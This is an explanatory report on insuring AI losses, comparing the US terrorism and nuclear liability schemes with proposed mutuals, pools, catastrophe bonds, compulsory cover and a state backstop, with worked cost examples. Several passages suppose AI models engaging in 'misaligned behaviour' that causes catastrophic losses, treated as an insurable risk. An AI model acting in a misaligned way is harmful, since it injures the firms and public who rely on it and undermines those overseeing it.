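Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies without charging separately for it. Afterwards they could no longer estimate the chance of an attack or be sure of staying solvent after one. Insurers and reinsurers abandoned the market, according to an American Bankers Association letter to Congress quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Trout and colleagues report that airlines could not fly and developers stopped major construction projects because their loans required insurance, although their aircraft and buildings were undamaged.

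Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the federal government pays part of the claims after a large attack. Four rules determine how much it pays:

1. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires insured losses above $5 million.
2. Federal payments start only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year.
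3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums on eligible policies, and 20% of its losses above that. The government pays the other 80%.
4. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above $100 billion in a year.

Suppose the same terms applied to the portfolio of 1,000 firms when a shared model fails and all of them claim. The insurer owes $500 million. It collected about $16 million in premiums the year before, so its deductible is $3.2 million. It pays the deductible plus a fifth of the rest, about $103 million in total, and the government pays $397 million. The insurer therefore needs $103 million of capital instead of $500 million, and the price of cover that includes the shock falls from $78,400 to about $27,300 a policy.

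The government pays in one year out of 100, so its average cost is about $4,000 a policy. The premium falls by much more, over $50,000, because an insurer must hold the money before the disaster, while a government can borrow it afterwards.

Because of the deductible, however, the formula oddly helps most when an insurer has taken on a great deal of risk for little premium. A large insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums would have to pay the first $1 billion itself, so it would get no help with the same $500 million loss.

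The federal government has never made a payment under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years, and the Senate passed its own version unanimously on 28 September. The two bills differ on important thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House bill would raise the threshold for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. It would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun considering an attack for certification (Legal Newsline, 2026, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*).

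The wide support suggests that the programme is useful even though it has never paid out. BOMA International (2026), a trade body for owners and managers of commercial buildings, says that when Congress let the programme lapse for two weeks around the start of 2015, borrowers fell into technical default on their loans. BOMA was lobbying for the extension, so it had reason to stress the damage.

CSIS notes that the act applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it could already cover an attack by terrorists using an AI model. It could not cover losses from model errors or misaligned behaviour, because it requires a person who meant to coerce the public or the government. It also excludes professional liability policies, under which many claims for bad advice from an AI system would fall.

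### Nuclear power and shared payments

Private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large reactors must now buy $500 million of liability cover for each site from private insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. About 95 reactors take part, so these payments could raise about $15 billion. Trout and colleagues give a figure of about $13 billion, which matches an older, lower charge per reactor.

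The law limits each operator's payment to about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. Operators don't need to keep $158 million ready, which makes the arrangement cheap in ordinary years, but victims might have to wait for compensation.

The act also limits the operator's liability to the private cover and the shared payments, about $15.5 billion in total. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation victims need, but it has not set an amount. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion. Even without the 8 trillion yen for dismantling the plant, the estimate is over seven times the American limit.

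In return for the limit on their liability, nuclear operators give up most legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The insurance also covers suppliers that might share the blame. Insurers therefore have less need to guess how courts will divide responsibility and can concentrate on the reactor's safety.

The worst American nuclear accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the private insurers about $71 million. Operators have never had to make the shared payments, so the system's record does not show that $15.5 billion would be enough. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government a modest profit, and credit it with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market.

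### Arrangements proposed for AI

The table lists six arrangements, the test each one makes easier to meet, and the AI losses it would help with most. Leung and colleagues evaluate most of them for the case where a shared foundation model fails.

| Arrangement | Test it eases | AI losses it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding upstream failures | Independence | Ordinary model errors at single firms |
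| Industry mutual | Affordable premium, moral hazard | Routine errors in one sector, or misuse and misaligned behaviour at large developers |
| Reinsurance pool | Independence | Failures that hit some insurers much harder than others |
| Catastrophe bond | Limited largest loss | Long outages and other events with a clear start |
| Compulsory cover | Affordable premium | Misuse and misaligned behaviour at developers that would not otherwise buy |
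| State backstop | Limited largest loss | Catastrophes of any kind |

Leung and colleagues expect the private arrangements to form first. Firms can already write promises of compensation and the use of a second model provider into their contracts. Pools, bonds and a backstop need enough incident data to define their triggers, and enough losses to persuade anyone to pay for them.

### Leaving out the shared failure

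If the insurer excludes upstream failures (those of the companies that supply the models), the remaining losses are independent again. The ordinary policy in the portfolio then costs $16,100, and the insurer can still cover mistakes such as a chatbot misquoting a refund rule.

Each firm bears the excluded loss and usually cannot recover it from the model's provider, whose contract typically limits its liability. A firm can reduce the risk by arranging a second provider. Leung and colleagues warn that this works only if the firm can actually switch, which it could show by testing the switch in advance.

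An insurer can also pay a small part of a shared loss. Suppose each policy pays at most $50,000 if a provider fails, instead of $500,000. The insurer then owes at most $50 million, but it still has to hold capital for all 1,000 payments. The premium therefore rises by about $4,500, while the added cover pays the buyer only $500 a year on average. Many firms would do better to keep that risk themselves.

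CSIS objects to exclusions that come without an alternative. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now, but agree that insurers who did nothing else would largely be abandoning their role in the economy.

### Mutuals owned by their policyholders

A mutual can help with moral hazard and price, because its members know their own industry, set the standards, and keep any profit. Leung and colleagues think mutuals or similar member-owned insurers are plausible in sectors where firms use AI in similar ways. Members would pay for routine losses together and buy reinsurance for larger ones. A mutual of hospitals, for example, would see every member's claims and could compare their AI systems.

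Trout and colleagues propose a different mutual for the few companies that develop the most advanced models. They compare it with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear operators, and consider that mutual critical to the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The developers would insure one another against catastrophes, share safety research, and check one another's work. Traditional insurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money.

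A mutual doesn't remove moral hazard by itself. In the earlier example, three months of extra testing cost a developer $15 million in sales and saved $20 million in expected losses. If five developers shared all losses equally, the developer that tested would save only $4 million, and the other four would save $16 million between them. That developer would release the model early unless the mutual could make it wait. The other members would have a reason to insist on the delay, but competition authorities might object to rivals deciding together when each may release a product.

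There are also few developers to share a loss. A $20 billion fund would require $4 billion from each of five companies, about 25 times what an operator owes for one reactor. A disaster at one developer would probably frighten investors away from the others just when those developers had to pay the mutual. A developer might also prefer its own captive insurer, which OpenAI has considered, because the developer would keep control of its releases.

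### Pooling among insurers

In a reinsurance pool, insurers pay into a common fund that helps pay any member's unusually large claims. Britain set up Pool Re for terrorism in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove commercial reinsurers from the market. In 2018 Pool Re extended its cover to physical damage from cyberterrorism, so a pool can take on a digital risk its founders had not anticipated.

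A pool helps with AI only if its members face different shocks. Suppose nine insurers each hold a portfolio like the one in the example, and three portfolios depend on each of three model providers. If one provider fails, three insurers owe $500 million each. If all nine share the $1.5 billion, each pays about $167 million. Every insurer now pays in three years out of 100 instead of one, but it needs only a third of the capital. If all nine portfolios depended on the same provider, each insurer would still owe $500 million, the same as without the pool.

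Leung and colleagues see two further obstacles. A pool needs rules to stop insurers from contributing only their worst policies, and it is hard to decide who belongs in a pool of companies that use AI, since nearly every company may soon use it. Insurers with careful customers would have good reason to object to paying for others' losses.

### Catastrophe bonds without an agreed trigger

A catastrophe bond moves the largest losses from insurers to investors. The investors pay for the bond at the start, and a trust holds their money so that it is available if the insurer needs it. They earn a high rate of interest, but if a specified event occurs, they lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims.

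The bond needs a trigger that both sides can check. For a hurricane, it might be the wind speed at a named place. For AI, Leung and colleagues mention an outage, a faulty update, a provider withdrawing a model, or total claims above a threshold. They conclude that the market has no accepted trigger, because the provider's problem may bear little relation to insurers' losses. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage could pay when few firms had claimed, and would pay nothing if a model stayed online for six weeks while giving wrong drug doses.

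A trigger based on total claims would track losses much more closely, but investors would have to trust insurers to sort claims by cause. Investors would also depend on records that firms and model providers may not have kept.

Some proponents hope the price of such a bond would reveal what investors collectively believe about the danger. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers know far more than investors and somebody would still have to measure the risk before selling the bond. They also note that bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover for cyber risk, which insurers have much more experience with than AI risk.

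Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because a storm has little effect on their other holdings. A bond covering AI failures may not offer this advantage. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch. An AI failure bad enough to trigger the bond could also lower the value of investors' shares, so they may want a higher rate than they accept for hurricanes.

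### Making developers buy cover

A government can require AI developers to hold insurance, as American states require drivers to. This eases the problem that firms see no reason to insure against losses they could never pay, and it keeps careful firms in the pool. Trout wants a narrow requirement that covers catastrophes rather than routine losses and that a developer could not meet with a captive insurer it owned alone. He contrasts this with a broad but shallow requirement, which developers could meet with ordinary policies that would do little about the largest disasters.

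He also hopes the requirement would lead to a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers. A single insurer could need less capital. Five insurers that each sold one $20 billion policy would need $100 billion between them, while one insurer covering all five developers could hold $20 billion if it was confident that no two would have a catastrophe in the same year. If capital cost 8% a year, each developer's share of that cost would fall from $1.6 billion to $320 million a year. The saving would shrink if thieves stole models from several developers at once, or if similar training methods made several models misbehave in similar ways.

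Requiring developers to buy cover doesn't ensure that insurers will sell it. Insurers' limits are far below $20 billion, and nobody can yet calculate the chance of a catastrophic loss. Congress could oblige insurers to offer the cover, as it did for terrorism, but in that case it also agreed to pay most of the largest claims. If Congress required developers to buy cover today, they might be unable to comply, and the government would have to stop them from operating or excuse them.

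Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers have a poor record of making firms safer, and argue that governments should regulate AI directly. Trout himself considers the objections that insurers may be unable to price the risk, that the insurance industry may gain too much political influence, and that a requirement to insure may displace rules that prevent harm. The last objection would be weaker if the law required both testing and insurance.

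A requirement to insure also depends on what developers are liable for. Trout and colleagues mention a proposal under which the whole industry would owe whatever a developer could not pay after a catastrophe. This takes the idea of shared payments from the nuclear industry without setting up a fund. Scholars disagree on whether to limit punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant. Limiting them would make the largest claim easier to estimate. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to expand them instead, so that a developer that narrowly avoided a catastrophe would pay for the danger it had created.

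### A state backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but phase it in after governments have collected data on incidents. It prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism one, with private cover first, shared industry payments next and federal money last. The private cover might be about $500 million and the shared payments some tens of billions. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure. Both works come from interested parties, since Trout works for a company that insures AI, and Fathom, a non-profit that paid for the CSIS paper, promotes the independent auditors that the paper recommends.

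The government backstop would cover the part of the loss that private insurers can't, whether the cause is misuse, misaligned behaviour or a model error that spreads to thousands of firms. It would not make such a loss less likely, and the government would still have to define which losses qualify. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who decides. It points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused a claim after the 2017 NotPetya attack, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until January 2024, when the parties settled a day before a hearing in New Jersey's Supreme Court.

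For AI, defining the covered event would probably cause more trouble. If a law covered only misaligned behaviour, every large claim would lead to a dispute over whether error or misalignment caused the loss. Congress could avoid this by defining the event by its size and the number of firms affected, and leaving the cause to later investigation.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance law scholar, question whether a special arrangement is needed. CSIS reports their view that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing.

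That reply is incomplete, because a promise to pay can change what companies do long before anyone collects on it. The terrorism programme has never paid a claim, yet Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

China has chosen a different kind of state support. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines for insuring priority technologies, including AI, to speed up their adoption. The guidelines call for a national system of reserves to support specialised policies, with trials in three regions. CSIS advises against copying this approach because the Chinese state controls the largest insurers.

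### Whether a backstop rewards recklessness

If the state pays for the worst accidents, developers have less reason to prevent them. Suppose extra testing costs a developer $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The testing saves society $500 million a year on average, so it is worthwhile. But if the state pays for everything above the first $500 million of damage, the developer saves only $2.5 million a year on average and won't pay for the testing.

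Supporters reply that the industry should keep a large share of the loss. Suppose the developer still pays the first $500 million, and five developers then split the next $20 billion equally. The table shows who would gain from the testing.

| Who pays | Share of a $100 billion loss | Yearly saving from testing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $4.5 billion | $22.5 million |
| The other four developers | $16 billion | $80 million |
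| The state | $79.5 billion | $397.5 million |

The shared payments raise the developer's own saving ninefold and give its rivals a reason to watch it. But all five developers together would save only about $100 million, a third of what the testing costs. If the tests cost $60 million, the group would want them even though the developer alone would not.

Even without a backstop, the developer could lose no more than its own assets. If it had $20 billion, the testing would save it $100 million a year, almost exactly what the five developers would save together under the shared scheme. So the scheme doesn't greatly weaken the industry's total incentive to test, but it moves most of that incentive from the company that makes the decision to its competitors. Whether the scheme encourages recklessness therefore depends on whether the competitors, or the government, can insist on the tests.

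Trout and colleagues argue that the government also can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already have a free, unwritten backstop. If the government commits to helping in advance, it can ask for premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of what models can do in a cyberattack or in making biological weapons, which no private insurer could produce.

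In the example, a premium equal to the state's expected cost would be $795 million a year without the testing and $397.5 million with it. If a developer received the whole discount and also saved $22.5 million on its own share, it would gain $120 million a year by paying for the tests. The state could offer the discount only if it could verify the tests and judge how much they reduced the danger, which nobody can yet do for catastrophic misaligned behaviour.
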